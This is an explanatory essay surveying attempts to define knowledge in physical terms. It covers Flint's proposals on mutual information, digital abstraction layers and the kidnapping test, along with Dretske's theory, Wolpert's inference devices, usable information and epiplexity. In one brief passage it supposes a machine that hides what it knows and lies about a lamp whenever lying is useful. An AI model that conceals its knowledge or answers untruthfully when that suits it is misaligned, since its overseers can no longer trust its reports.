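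Suppose the container has eight bays, and an object sits in one of them with equal chance. A computer looks for the object with a camera and writes the number of the bay in its memory. Before anyone reads the memory there are log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty about where the object is, and a perfect record removes all of them. If the record is right 90% of the time, and its errors fall evenly on the other seven bays, the uncertainty that remains is

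H(X|Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ (0.1/7) ≈ 0.75 bits,

so the record carries about 2.25 bits. The tester could calculate this figure without knowing that the region contains a computer.

But she would get a similar figure for the computer's casing. Light striking the casing excites electrons and breaks chemical bonds. Suppose that the container is deterministic, like a Game of Life board, and that the runs differ only in where the object starts. Then any later difference between the runs is due to its starting position. If the eight starting positions leave the casing in eight different microscopic states, the casing carries the full 3 bits, which is more than the camera carries if it errs one time in ten.

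Almost everything in the container has this property. Flint later remarked that the hair follicles on a person's head surely correspond to the surroundings in more detail than any mental model the person could put into words. Mutual information is also symmetric, so the object carries as much information about the memory as the memory does about the object. Requiring that the object affect the record and not the reverse would fix the symmetry, but the casing would still qualify because the object affects it too.

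Self-knowledge causes a separate problem. A computer that uses an electron microscope to draw a circuit diagram of its own processor is clearly learning something. But the mutual information between any variable and itself is its whole entropy,

I(X;X) = H(X) − H(X|X) = H(X),

so the computer had the maximum before it began, and so does every rock. Flint adds that this quantity stays constant over time. That isn't quite right, because a thing's entropy can change, but the correction makes matters worse. A computer that fills its memory with random numbers raises its own entropy, and would count as getting to know itself better.

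One of Flint's readers asked whether some *part* of the computer accumulates knowledge about the whole. This is a reasonable repair. If we treat the memory as the region and the processor as its environment, the mutual information between them starts near zero and rises as the diagram takes shape. But this doesn't help with the rock. The two halves of a rock share their chemistry and much of their history, so each would count as having a good deal of knowledge about the other.

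### Noise and small disturbances

Another reader doubted that the casing carries the information at all. In a real container, light from many other things also strikes the casing, and the tester doesn't know how those things are arranged. Suppose the mark on the casing gives the number of the bay plus an unknown number from 0 to 7, wrapping around from 8 to 1. If all eight values are equally likely, the mark carries 0 bits about the object, although the object helped to cause it. Cryptographers use the same effect in the one-time pad, which hides a message by combining it with a random key.

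This reply is correct about the one-time pad, but ordinary noise rarely hides information so completely. Suppose each microscopic trace on the casing points to the correct answer to a yes-or-no question about the object only 50.1% of the time. If the errors are independent, a majority vote among about six million traces will be wrong less than one time in a million. A casing has far more than six million atoms. To hide the object's position completely, the noise would have to affect all the traces together, as a key does.

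The reply also makes the answer depend on which other things we are unsure about. The reader accepted this, and said that an entity more certain about the other influences would see the imprints as accumulating knowledge, as with photographic film. But Flint's tester has no such entity to consult, so she has to decide which features of the container to vary from run to run. She could make the casing count as having knowledge by holding the other objects still, or as lacking it by moving them about.

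In the comment that raised the doubt about agents, Jemist suggested a different way to distinguish maps from rocks. Perhaps knowledge is the kind of correspondence that survives small disturbances to the thing that acquires it. A ship's crew would draw the same map if we moved the ship a couple of atoms to the left, but a rock on the moon moved that far would not acquire the same mutual information with human history.

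The proposal seems to me the best of the goal-free repairs, if we state it in terms of codes. The displaced rock still receives light from the Earth, and its atoms still depend on what people do, but a codebook for the original rock would no longer work. A reader of the ship's map can use one code for all the slightly different ships. We can check this by disturbing the system and trying the old code, without asking what anybody wants.

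The proposal excludes the faint microscopic traces that troubled Flint, but many things that know nothing also carry robust traces. A footprint in wet cement would look the same if we had moved a few of the cement's atoms beforehand. If the object in the container were a bright lamp, the casing's paint might fade on the side facing it, and no small disturbance would change which side faded. Jemist recognised that some counterexamples would remain.

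### Levels of description

Computers are designed to resist small disturbances. The electrons in a memory cell can be arranged in an immense number of ways, but the circuits respond only to whether the charge is high or low. Flint calls this kind of grouping of physical arrangements into high-level states, in which each high-level state predicts the next, a *digital abstraction layer*. In his third definition, knowledge is the mutual information between the high-level states of such a layer inside the region and the detailed physical state of the whole system.

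The genome qualifies. Each position holds one of four bases, so it can store up to 2 bits. One of Flint's examples is a pattern in the Game of Life that plays the Game of Life. Each of its large "cells" is a block of many thousands of ordinary cells, and machinery between the blocks passes signals that switch the large cells on and off by the usual rules. Anyone who knows which large cells are on can predict which will be on next.

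Most groupings don't have this property. Suppose we record only whether each row of an ordinary board has an odd or even number of live cells. Two boards with the same high-level description can then have different descriptions one step later. Three live cells side by side in an otherwise empty board give one odd row, and at the next step they become a vertical line, which gives three. Three live cells in the same row with wide gaps between them give the same starting description, but they all die at the next step, leaving no odd rows.

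I doubt that this definition rules out the casing, though Flint thought it would. If the light breaks chemical bonds and the bonds stay broken, we can group the casing's states by which of the eight bays would have produced their pattern of damage. The casing then stays in the same group from one moment to the next, so its current group predicts its next one. New light can change the pattern, but new images from the camera can change the computer's memory too. To exclude the casing, we would have to say that this grouping is too contrived, and prediction alone gives us no reason to say that.

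A reader found a more basic fault in a comment on *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*, the post that sets out the definition. The detailed state of a system completely determines its high-level state, so the mutual information between the two is just the entropy of the high-level state. Flint agreed, and gave up his hope that layers would explain self-knowledge. His definition also compares the region with the whole system, which includes the region. As a result, three memory cells score 3 bits whether they hold the number of the bay or the results of coin tosses. We can distinguish the two cases by comparing the cells only with their surroundings, but the definition then excludes self-knowledge.

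duck_master, who credited the rock as a quantum object with knowledge of human affairs, avoids the search for a privileged level. On this view, what a thing knows depends on the level at which we describe it. The rock as a macroscopic object contains its larger fractures and roughly what chemicals it is made of, but nothing about people. duck_master's answer to TAG was that knowledge as a whole can't be absent, but that knowledge of a particular fact can.

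This is a consistent position, and physicists already treat entropy in much the same way. But it gives Flint little help with the robot vacuum cleaner, because duck_master would say that even a machine that has only filmed people has knowledge of their psychology. duck_master later added a separate notion of *actionable* knowledge, which refers to an agent because it requires a representation simple enough for one to act on without much difficulty. Flint liked the emphasis but doubted that simplicity was enough. Notches in a piece of wood can record the moon's path very simply, yet they don't give their owner what a textbook of Newtonian mechanics does.

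### Why a model never beats the recording

Suppose a second machine starts with the same images as Flint's data recorder, works out how the objects in the container move, and keeps only the resulting model. Most people would say the second machine has learned more, but its model can't have more mutual information with the objects than the recorder's images do.

The reason is a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let X be the state of the world, Y the recording and Z the model. If the program that builds the model receives nothing from the world except through the recording, then

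I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

To see why, we can calculate the information that the recording and the model jointly carry about the world in two ways:

I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

The term I(X;Z|Y) is the information about X that the model adds for someone who already has the recording, and it is zero by assumption. The term I(X;Y|Z) is the information about X that the recording adds for someone who already has the model, and it can't be negative because mutual information never is. So I(X;Y) is at least as large as I(X;Z).

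Suppose a photograph carries 3 bits of information about which bay the object is in and, independently, 500 bits about scratches on the floor. A program that replaces the photograph with the bay number reduces the total from 503 bits to 3. If the program keeps the photograph and writes the number beside it, the total stays at 503, and no further processing of the photograph can raise it.

The assumption can fail. A cartographer who uses her memory of an earlier voyage to interpret a new survey adds information that the survey lacked. But if that memory was in the region from the start, the tester has already counted it, so the total still can't rise.

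I think this is a more serious objection than the one about the casing. A better choice of grouping or probabilities might exclude the casing, but the inequality holds for every choice of probabilities, and for every level of description at which both the recording and the model are visible. The only way to avoid it is to choose a level at which the recording is partly hidden. When somebody develops a photographic film, the film as a whole gains no information about the scene, but the part visible to the naked eye does. Similarly, we might count only the information that some limited reader could extract from a computer's memory, but we would then have to specify the reader and how much work it may do.

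### A single container

Mutual information is an average over many runs, while Flint's claimant points to one container. There are measures that apply to single cases. *Statistical learning does not always entail knowledge* (2025) uses such "local" measures to study how an agent learns about a proposition, and observes that information theorists have otherwise concentrated almost entirely on averages. A standard local measure compares the probability of a fact x before and after a record y:

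i(x;y) = log₂ [p(x|y) / p(x)].

With the 90% camera, a correct record raises the probability of the true bay from 0.125 to 0.9 and scores about +2.85 bits. A wrong record lowers it to about 0.014 and scores about −3.13 bits. The average over all runs is still 2.25 bits. This improves on mutual information alone because a negative score marks an error. But the score still relies on probabilities drawn from other runs, and the casing has local scores too.

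Chloe Thompson, commenting on Flint's opening post, suggested a measure that needs no probabilities. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K(x), is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. K(x|r) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it is given r as input. Thompson proposed that the knowledge a region r contains about x is

K(x) − K(x|r).

If x is a long description of a coastline and r is a file containing the map, a very short program can turn one into the other, and the difference is large. The measure would also apply to an inscribed rock from space, even if we had no idea who or what made the inscription. A map drawn at random that happened to be right would count as knowledge too, which Thompson thought an advantage. Some readers may disagree because of Gettier's cases, in which a justified belief is true only by luck and so doesn't seem to be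 knowledge.

Thompson soon doubted the suggestion. The shortest program might take a billion years to run, so a region could score highly even if nobody could ever extract the answer. She also found that the expected value of her measure is close to ordinary mutual information, so the data recorder again scores higher.

### Building up from mutual information

A commenter on Flint's post about mutual information recommends accepting the simple definition and building on it. Any object would "know about" an event if the two had mutual information, and more demanding kinds of knowledge would be defined in terms of this one. Know-how, for example, could be an object's ability to take part successfully in a pattern. In this sense, a screw knows how to fit a threaded hole of the right size.

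The comment then introduces a *goal predicate*, a condition that an object may or may not satisfy. An object learns relative to a goal predicate if experience tends to increase the range of situations in which the object satisfies it. Information is accessible relative to the same predicate if having it makes the object better at satisfying the predicate. If an event slightly rearranges some of your cells while you are asleep, you have mutual information with the event, but that information can't help you achieve any of your goals.

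This handles the data recorder well. The images and the model may contain the same facts about how people behave, but a machine trying to predict people will do better with the model. Flint responded that someone now has to say what a goal predicate is. This is difficult because a predicate can be any condition. Relative to the condition "has a mark on the side facing the object", the light that strikes the casing makes the casing more successful, so the casing has access to its information. To exclude this, we need to know which conditions are really the casing's goals, and presumably it has none.

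So the layered approach can begin without goals, but it needs them to reach anything like knowledge in Flint's sense. This fits Jemist's suspicion quite well, and leaves open whether physics can supply the goals.

### Dretske's theory

Philosophers tried to explain knowledge in terms of information long before Flint. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske proposed that a person knows that something is so if the information that it is so causes, or sustains, her belief. For Dretske, a signal carries the information that the object is in bay 3 only if the probability that it is there is 1, given the signal and what the receiver already knows. The 90% camera never meets this standard, even though it carries 2.25 bits on average.

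Dretske's reason was that information should survive copying. If a record that is right 90% of the time were good enough, then a copy made with the same reliability should be too, and so should a copy of that copy. After eight steps, the last record is more likely to be wrong than right. His standard also gives the usual verdict that Smith doesn't know, since evidence that Jones owns a Ford can't carry the information that he owns one if he doesn't.

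One objection is that nothing outside mathematics has a probability of 1, since any wire can fail. Dretske answered that such remote possibilities don't count, just as dust on the floor doesn't count when we call a warehouse empty. He acknowledged that this makes knowledge partly pragmatic. Someone has to decide which possibilities matter, and it is hard to see how they could do so from the physics of the wire.

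Dretske's comparison of a photograph with a sentence is useful for thinking about the data recorder. A photograph of a cup of coffee shows that the cup contains coffee, but it also shows the cup's colour, how full it is and what is next to it. The sentence "the cup has coffee in it" carries only the first fact. Dretske thought that a mind has to make this kind of conversion, and that it does so by discarding information. Recognising coffee means responding in the same way to many different views of it. The data processing inequality is therefore not a problem for his theory, which holds that losing information is part of how a system comes to know something.

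But belief requires more than discarding information. A program could sort the recorder's images into "coffee" and "no coffee" and then never consult the results. Dretske also required the internal state to help control what the system does, and to do so because of its content. His account of belief therefore brings use back into the theory, though in 1981 only as a causal role, which physics can describe. But almost every state has some effects. The marks on the casing slightly change how it reflects light, and we don't regard this as the casing acting on its information. To distinguish control from mere influence, Dretske needed to say more about the system being controlled.

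In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske argues that an internal state becomes a belief when learning gives it a role in producing movement because of what it indicates about the world. A rat presses a bar when it hears a tone because doing so brought food in the past. This explains why the rat's internal state matters to what it does, but only if food is a reward for the rat. The theory, which started with only probabilities, therefore now depends on an animal's needs.

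## Is knowledge the ability to answer questions at an affordable cost?

Logicians have a definition of knowledge that uses no probabilities and, at first sight, no agents. They start with a set of possible worlds, each a complete way that things might be. A system knows a fact if the fact holds in every world compatible with the system's present state. In the example of the object hidden in one of eight bays, if the camera never errs, then the object is in bay 3 in every world where the computer's memory reads "3", so the computer knows where it is. If the camera errs one time in ten, the computer doesn't know, because the object could be in any of the eight bays when the memory reads "3".

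This definition suits machines that have nothing like beliefs. *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* (Rosenschein, 1985) criticises the view that a machine knows a fact only if it stores a sentence expressing that fact or can derive one from other stored sentences. It instead defines knowledge by how the machine's state relates to its surroundings. *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1986) reports that knowledge defined this way can obey S5, a standard logic of knowledge, even if the machine stores no formulas. In S5, nobody can know a falsehood, and anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. A lift controller could know that the doors are shut because one of its switches closes only when they are shut.

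The definition guarantees that whatever a system knows is true, since the actual world is always among those compatible with the system's state. But whether the system counts as knowing something depends on which worlds the tester includes. If she includes one in which the switch has stuck, the lift controller no longer knows about the doors. Dretske had the same difficulty when he required a probability of 1.

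David Wolpert's *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) describes two further faults in the definition. One is that, by the definition, a rock on the moon can know that it is in sunlight. Sunlight warms the rock, so its temperature can rule out every world in which it is in the dark.

The other fault is logical omniscience, which means that anyone who knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them. Suppose someone truthfully tells you that the product of two prime numbers is 7,387. In every world where that is the product, the primes are 83 and 89, so by the definition you already know the factors. You would also know them if the primes had hundreds of digits each, although no known method lets an ordinary computer find such factors in a reasonable time. Logicians have tried to fix this by limiting the agent's reasoning or by admitting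 "impossible" worlds, but Wolpert thinks none of these repairs is broadly convincing.

He argues that the problem of the rock arises because the definition ignores who holds knowledge. In his view, knowledge belongs to a sentient agent, who can answer questions about what she knows.

### Inference devices

Wolpert therefore builds the ability to answer questions into his own definition. Let U be a set of possible histories of the universe, each covering all of space and time. Any physical quantity has a value that depends on the history, so we can write Γ(u) for its value in history u. A device has two features that also depend on the history. Its setup, X(u), is the way it is configured, including the question it faces. Its answer, Y(u), is yes or no. The device *infers* Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, there is a setup x such that

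in every history u with X(u) = x, Y(u) is yes exactly when Γ(u) = γ.

Suppose a lamp is either red or green, and a device with a dial can face either of two questions about it. There are four kinds of history:

| History | Setup | Lamp | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | "Is it red?" | red | yes |
| b | "Is it red?" | green | no |
| c | "Is it green?" | red | no |
| d | "Is it green?" | green | yes |

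With the dial at "Is it red?", the device answers yes exactly when the lamp is red, and with the dial at "Is it green?", it answers yes exactly when the lamp is green. The device therefore infers the colour. If it answered yes in history c, it would fail, because no setting would make it answer yes exactly when the lamp is green.

Wolpert finds this structure in observation, prediction, memory and control. An observer answers after seeing the lamp and a forecaster answers before it lights up, but the same condition applies to both. In control, the setup may change the lamp.

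Inference isn't enough for knowledge, because a machine can satisfy the definition of inference by controlling the lamp. Suppose one setting turns the lamp green and displays "no", and another turns it red and displays "no". The first display correctly answers "Is it red?" and the second correctly answers "Is it green?". If we add an idle setting that always displays "yes", so that both answers occur, the machine satisfies the definition, even though it can only ever indicate which colour the lamp is not.

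Wolpert adds a stronger condition, which he calls physical knowledge. Let W be a set of histories, such as all those in which the lamp is red. A device physically knows over W that the lamp is red if three things are true:

- It infers the lamp's colour, and so answers correctly outside W as well as inside it.
- W contains histories in which the device faces "Is it red?", and it answers yes in all of them.
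- For every other colour, W contains histories in which the device faces the question about that colour, and it answers no in all of them.

The device with the dial passes, because the answer is yes in history a and no in history c. The machine that controls the lamp fails, because it is never asked "Is it red?" while the lamp is red. Wolpert requires correct answers outside W because a person using the device can't tell in advance whether the actual history is in W.

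### What no device can know

Some limits follow from the definition of inference alone. For example, no device can infer its own answer, because it would need a setup under which its answer is yes exactly when its answer is no.

Two devices, Alice and Bob, also can't both infer each other if we can configure them independently, so that every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. If Alice can infer Bob's answer, she has a setup for the question "Is Bob answering yes?" in which her answer always matches his. If Bob can infer Alice's answer, he has a setup for "Is Alice answering no?" in which his answer is always the opposite of hers. Since the setups are independent, some history contains both, and in that history their answers would have to be both the same and different, which is impossible.

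The argument holds whatever the laws of physics are and however powerful the two devices are. Pierre-Simon Laplace claimed that a sufficiently vast intellect could predict everything. Wolpert concludes that this claim is wrong, in a limited sense, even if the universe is deterministic.

But the theorem only rules out *guaranteed* success. When he assigns probabilities to histories, Wolpert can construct a case in which each device infers the other almost perfectly. Accuracy is still strongly limited if the devices' setups are statistically independent. For two such devices with two equally likely setups each, the product of their accuracies can't exceed 1/4, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

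### Has the agent gone?

Flint wanted a definition without agents among its basic ingredients. Wolpert's formal device seems to meet this requirement, because it is only a pair of functions and the proofs use nothing else. But his motivating example is an agent who is "alive and of sound mind", considers a question and believes her answer to it, and he builds these conditions into U, the set of histories over which the device must be right.

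Wolpert's earlier *Physical limits of inference* (2007) gives the observer an even larger role. A scientist reads an instrument's display, and her interpretation gives the display its meaning. Without that interpretation, the display is just a pattern coupled to the thing observed. The definition can do without the scientist, however, because Wolpert then describes a variant that contains only "inanimate" hardware, in which the configuration of the apparatus also specifies the question.

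Unfortunately, removing her seems to make the moon rock qualify as having knowledge again. Suppose the rock is warm exactly when it is in sunlight. Let the setup be whether a small hollow in the rock is empty or contains dust. Let the answer be yes if the rock is warm and the hollow is empty, or if the rock is cold and the hollow contains dust, and no otherwise. Then the answer is yes exactly when the rock is in sunlight if the hollow is empty, and exactly when the rock is in the dark if the hollow contains dust. This pair of functions therefore infers whether the rock is in sunlight. It also meets the conditions for physical knowledge, as long as both states of the hollow can occur in sunlight.

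Wolpert says that his theory doesn't attribute knowledge to the rock, because a rock can't answer questions. It can't in the ordinary sense, but his formal definition accepts any two-valued function of the history as an answer. He acknowledges that his notion of inference is very permissive, and that a device counts as inferring something even if it is right by accident.

We can't exclude the rock by limiting how complex the translation from physical states to answers may be. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (Wolpert and Korbel, 2025) discusses a similar problem about computation. A single physical system can count as performing many different computations, often infinitely many, depending on how we decode its states. Wolpert and Korbel suggest limiting the complexity of the decoding, so that the decoding doesn't perform the computation itself. This is a sensible way to deal with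 elaborate codebooks, but the rock would still qualify, because combining "warm or cold" with "dust or no dust" takes almost no computation.

We could do better with a causal condition, requiring that one part of the system carry the answer and that the setup affect this part. Turning the dial on the device that monitors the lamp changes what the display shows. The rock would fail this condition, because dust in the hollow does not change the rock's temperature and no other part of the rock displays the combined result. Physics can describe such a condition without mentioning minds, though someone still has to say what counts as one part.

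Purposes are harder to remove from the choice of histories. A thermometer fails Wolpert's test if U includes histories in which its glass has cracked. We could exclude those histories by listing the arrangements of atoms that count as an intact thermometer, but we would choose those arrangements because they let the thermometer do its job. Wolpert replies that any formal account of knowledge has to restrict the histories, since we can't ask what Bob knows in a universe without Bob. But requiring that Bob exists is a much weaker restriction than requiring that he is of sound mind and answers honestly.

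Flint worried about machines that hide what they know. A machine that lies about the lamp only when lying is useful would fail Wolpert's test if the tester read its answers from its display, so she would have to look for a truthful answer somewhere inside the machine.

### Knowing without working it out

Physical knowledge avoids logical omniscience. Wolpert's example is a thermometer that we can set to check whether the temperature is ten degrees. It shows "yes" at ten degrees and "no" at both five and minus five, so it doesn't distinguish temperatures above freezing from those below. If it has no other setting that makes this distinction, a person using it can physically know that the temperature is ten degrees without physically knowing that it is above freezing. She can easily infer the second fact from the first, but Wolpert does not count this reasoning as physical knowledge.

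One strange result is that a device can physically know that two things are both true without physically knowing that either one is. Wolpert accepts that his notion of knowledge differs from the everyday one and describes it as a strengthened form of inference.

The definition also doesn't account for how hard it is to produce an answer. A computer that needs a billion years to factorise a number still has a setup that leads to the right answer, so it passes if the tester reads the display late enough. For the prime numbers, we want to distinguish what someone can answer now from what she could answer after an absurd amount of work.

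### Counting affordable answers

One of Flint's readers proposed a definition that accounts for this work. The knowledge about a subject in a region is the number of yes-or-no questions about that subject that an observer could confidently answer by examining the region. The observer starts with no exposure to the subject and can use only a limited amount of effort. The reader also wanted to group similar questions, because otherwise "Does the apple weigh less than 10 kg?", "less than 10.1 kg?" and so on would make the total infinite.

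Under this proposal, the rock in orbit contains little knowledge of human affairs, because extracting any would take enormous effort. Flint liked the limit on effort, and applied it to four sources of knowledge about chemistry:

1. A textbook.
2. The journal papers from which one could work out the contents of the textbook.
3. The raw experimental data behind the papers.
4. The apparatus and materials with which one could produce the data.

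He thought that sources further down the list let one answer more questions, but with more effort. Suppose we can answer 1,000 questions from the textbook at an hour each, and 100,000 from the raw data at fifty hours each. If we allow ten hours per question, the textbook scores 1,000 and the data score 0. If we allow a hundred hours, the textbook still scores 1,000, but the data score 100,000.

This definition explains what is special about a textbook better than mutual information does. The author has already done most of the work that the reader would otherwise have to do. Another commenter described such knowledge as "crystallized computation".

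### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a formal measure of something similar. Let 𝒱 be the set of models that a reader is able to use. Each model f takes a record x and assigns probabilities to the possible values of the quantity Y that the reader wants to predict. If a model assigns probability p to the value that actually occurs, it incurs a penalty of −log₂ p bits, so a confident wrong prediction costs a lot. The remaining uncertainty about Y is the lowest average penalty that any model in 𝒱 can achieve:

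H_𝒱(Y|X) = inf over f in 𝒱 of E[−log₂ f[x](y)].

Usable information is the improvement that the record makes possible:

I_𝒱(X→Y) = H_𝒱(Y|∅) − H_𝒱(Y|X),

where ∅ means that the reader has no record. If 𝒱 contains every possible model, the measure is the same as mutual information.

The box with two fair coins shows how usable information can differ from mutual information. Suppose a reader wants to know whether the coins match but can look at only one thing in the box. Seeing either coin alone leaves the chance of a match at ½, so the coins give this reader 0 bits of usable information, although together they have 1 bit of mutual information with the answer. If a machine compares the coins and writes the result in a memory cell in the box, the reader can look at the cell and gain the full bit.

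Computation can create usable information, though the data processing inequality rules this out for mutual information. A model can therefore contain more usable information than the recording it was made from. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages, which share a lot of mutual information with an opponent's plans but are useless to a reader who can't decrypt them.

Unlike mutual information, the measure also depends on direction. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product is, as far as anyone knows, very hard for an ordinary computer. For a reader with limited time, the primes therefore contain usable information about the product, but the product contains almost none about the primes, a result the possible-worlds definition failed to give.

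Xu and colleagues also show that one can estimate usable information from samples, with a guaranteed margin of error, if 𝒱 is simple enough. Mutual information, by contrast, is hard to estimate for complicated data. This gives Flint a practical test, though he didn't ask for one.

But the measure uses the best model in 𝒱 and leaves out the effort of *finding* it. Suppose 𝒱 contains every program that finishes within a minute. One of these programs may have the opponent's secret key built in, and its existence is enough to make the encrypted messages count as highly usable. To exclude the rock in orbit, a tester would have to make sure that 𝒱 didn't contain a program with the rock's codebook built in.

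### Structure and noise

Later researchers have extended this idea. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) sets out a version that scores single records, with a negative score when the reader would do better to ignore the record. *Computational relative entropy* (2025) develops a quantum information theory for observers with limited computing power, and finds fundamental differences between what they can do and what observers with unlimited computing power can do. It leaves to future work a version of mutual information for observers with limited computing power.

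The extension most relevant to Flint is epiplexity, a measure that Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They imagine an observer with limited computing power who looks for the shortest description of some data. Part of this description is a model of the patterns in the data, and the rest records what the model can't predict. Epiplexity is the amount of information in the model. A picture of an animal has a lot of it. If we shuffle its pixels, the picture is still hard to predict but contains almost nothing to learn.

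Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life. An observer with unlimited computing power needs only the short rule and the starting position, since she can simulate everything else. An observer with less computing power has to learn which kinds of object appear on the grid and how they move and interact. Her model can contain more structure than the rule that produced the data. They make a similar point about AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules alone. Classical information theory implies that it learned almost nothing, because the rules and the learning procedure are both short.

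Epiplexity comes closer than mutual information to capturing the difference between the data recorder and a system with a model. It also doesn't require a specified task, and Finzi and colleagues state that the structure it measures may be irrelevant to any particular task.

But epiplexity measures how much there is to learn *from* something, while Flint asks how much knowledge a region contains *about* something else. A detailed textbook of imaginary chemistry could have as much epiplexity as a real one. To tell them apart, we would have to compare each book with actual chemicals, and then decide which questions about the chemicals to ask.

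### Who sets the exam?

Every proposal that considers the effort needed to answer questions needs an observer, a limit on that effort and a set of questions. The limit is the easiest to define physically, because we can measure effort in seconds, joules or steps of a specified machine. Polynomial time, a common standard in computer science, isn't enough here because it describes how the work grows as problems get larger, while Flint's container holds one rock of one size.

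Physics doesn't determine how much energy is too much to use for an answer, but perhaps it doesn't need to. Water boils at 100°C at sea level and at about 70°C on the summit of Everest, but this doesn't make boiling depend on agents. Similarly, we could describe a region by a curve that shows how many questions could be answered from it with each amount of energy. The textbook's curve would start to rise at a lower energy than the raw data's, but the raw data's curve would eventually rise higher. People's purposes would matter only for choosing a point on the curve.

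Choosing the observer is harder. One who knew nothing couldn't read English, so she would learn little more from the textbook than from a rock. One who already knew chemistry would learn nothing from it. We have to choose someone in between, and the result depends on what she already knows. In *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), a learner who sees only the prices produced by a simulation of market crises can learn a great deal from them, but there can be much less left to learn once she has the program's code.

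For a machine, a natural candidate for the observer is the rest of the machine. We could ask how much its other parts can extract from its memory with the time and energy they have. The data recorder would score low because nothing in it can interpret the images. The textbook would need a different treatment because no part of it reads the rest.

Choosing the questions is harder still. Flint noticed that a bench of apparatus can easily be used to find the distance between any two objects on it, but that someone pursuing a goal is more likely to ask which reactions will make a particular molecule. The second question is more general, since its answer applies to every flask of the same chemicals, but generality alone doesn't pick out the questions that matter. A chemist would have no use for a table of how dust settles on benches, even though it could be just as general.

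If the observer is the rest of the machine, the obvious questions to ask are those whose answers affect what the machine does. The tester could then observe how the machine's behaviour depends on the information in its memory, instead of asking questions.

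## Is knowledge whatever fits action to the world?

Flint's fourth definition identifies knowledge by what a system does. In one of his examples, a computer has to send a message to a satellite but has only enough power to transmit once. It searches the sky for the satellite's radio signal and combines many noisy observations into an estimate of the satellite's position. At the start, the computer has a fairly good chance of eventually reaching the satellite wherever it is. Just before transmission, the computer will almost certainly succeed if the satellite is at the estimated position, and fail if it is anywhere else.

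Flint finds this counterintuitive because we usually think knowledge makes people more flexible. He also imagines growing up in a community that bans technology, then leaving and learning to use a search engine. Learning this helps him find food and housing in many situations, but it would make him worse off in any world where search engines give wrong answers. There are far more ways to arrange matter so that a search engine is wrong than right. He therefore suggests that knowledge is the extent to which a system's expected performance depends on how its surroundings are arranged.

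### Swapping the track

Flint turns this into a test, which he describes as kidnapping the system:

1. Leave the system in one environment for a while.
2. Move it suddenly into a different but similar environment, without changing anything inside it.
3. Measure how well it performs there.
4. Compare this with how well it would have performed if it had been there from the start.
5. Repeat the test with many other environments. The more the move harms performance on average, the more the system had come to know about its original environment.

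This test is a thought experiment for a real container, but the tester could run it on a Game of Life board by copying a patch of cells into another board.

Flint applies the test to go-karts. One kart uses a camera to estimate the shape of the next turn and plans its steering. A simpler kart drives straight until it bumps into a wall, makes a small correction and continues. Another drives in the same way but records everything its sensors detect. We let each kart approach a right turn, then replace it with a left turn at the last moment. These lap times, in seconds, are invented:

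| Kart | Left turn from the start | Left turn swapped in | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans its steering | 40 | 47 | 7 |
| Bumps into walls | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Bumps into walls and records | 61 | 61 | 0 |

The planning kart loses time because it has already begun to steer right. The other two would have hit the wall anyway. The test therefore distinguishes the planning kart from the recorder, which mutual information could not do, because the recorder's full disk makes no difference to its score.

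However, the test can miss knowledge. Flint says that it works only on models that take time to build up. A kart that could see the new turn and change its plan instantly would lose no time. The test also can't detect knowledge of anything that is the same in every environment. If every track is slippery when wet, a kart that has learned this won't be at a disadvantage on any of them.

### Being wrong about the turn

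A system can also commit itself to something false. Flint expects a system's commitments to match the truth if we have set up its way of accumulating knowledge well, but the test doesn't check whether they do.

The test does catch some errors. Suppose the planning kart's camera is wired backwards, so that it sees left turns as right turns and vice versa. The kart approaches a right turn and prepares to steer left. If we then swap in a left turn, the kart takes 40 seconds, whereas it would have taken 47 if it had approached the left turn from the start. The swap saves it 7 seconds, so its score is negative, which we can treat as a sign of error.

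But suppose the camera works properly except at this right turn, where a shadow makes the track seem to bend left. If we swap in a left turn, the kart loses no time. If we swap in a straight stretch, it takes 47 seconds instead of 40. It loses 3.5 seconds on average, so by this test it has some knowledge of a turn it is about to get wrong.

We can fix this by reversing the test. We move the kart from other tracks to the real one, instead of from the real one to others, and ask whether it does worse there than a kart that approached the real track normally. A kart that sees the right turn correctly takes 40 seconds, and one prepared for something else takes 47, so the correct kart scores 7. The kart misled by the shadow takes 47 seconds either way, so it scores 0.

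The reversed test also excludes some damage that Flint's version would count as knowledge. If a kart wears out its tyres on gravel, it will be slower on tarmac than a kart that drove on tarmac from the start, but it will be slower on gravel too. A worn-in shoe is harder to exclude. It has moulded to its owner's foot, so it fits her better than a shoe that someone else wore in, and it fits other people worse. It passes both versions of the test, though few people would say it knows her foot.

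### Performance at what?

Scoring the karts by lap time also assumes something about what they are for. If somebody built the planning kart to hit the wall as hard as possible for a film stunt, a longer lap may be a better performance. The kart's score would then change sign even though its motion is the same.

The choice of measure matters for the data recorder too. Swapping the track doesn't make it race any worse. But if we measure how accurately its disk describes the track it ends up on, it does worse after the swap than if the kart had approached the left turn from the start, because the disk contains images of the approach to a right turn. By this measure, the recorder has accumulated knowledge, so Flint's verdict depends on judging it by its driving.

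We can't avoid the choice by accepting every measure on which a system would do worse after the move. Even the computer's casing would then qualify, as it did when any condition could be a goal predicate. To meet Flint's requirements, the tester would have to derive the right measures from physics, perhaps from what the system needs to survive.

### The map that nobody reads

Flint gave up the definition because of the sinking ship with its unused map of the coast. Nobody on board is doing anything that depends on the map, so no task would go worse if we moved the ship to another coast, and by this test the ship holds no knowledge. Yet we could go aboard and watch the crew drawing the map, and Flint thought it would be strange to deny that the map was knowledge just because nobody used it later.

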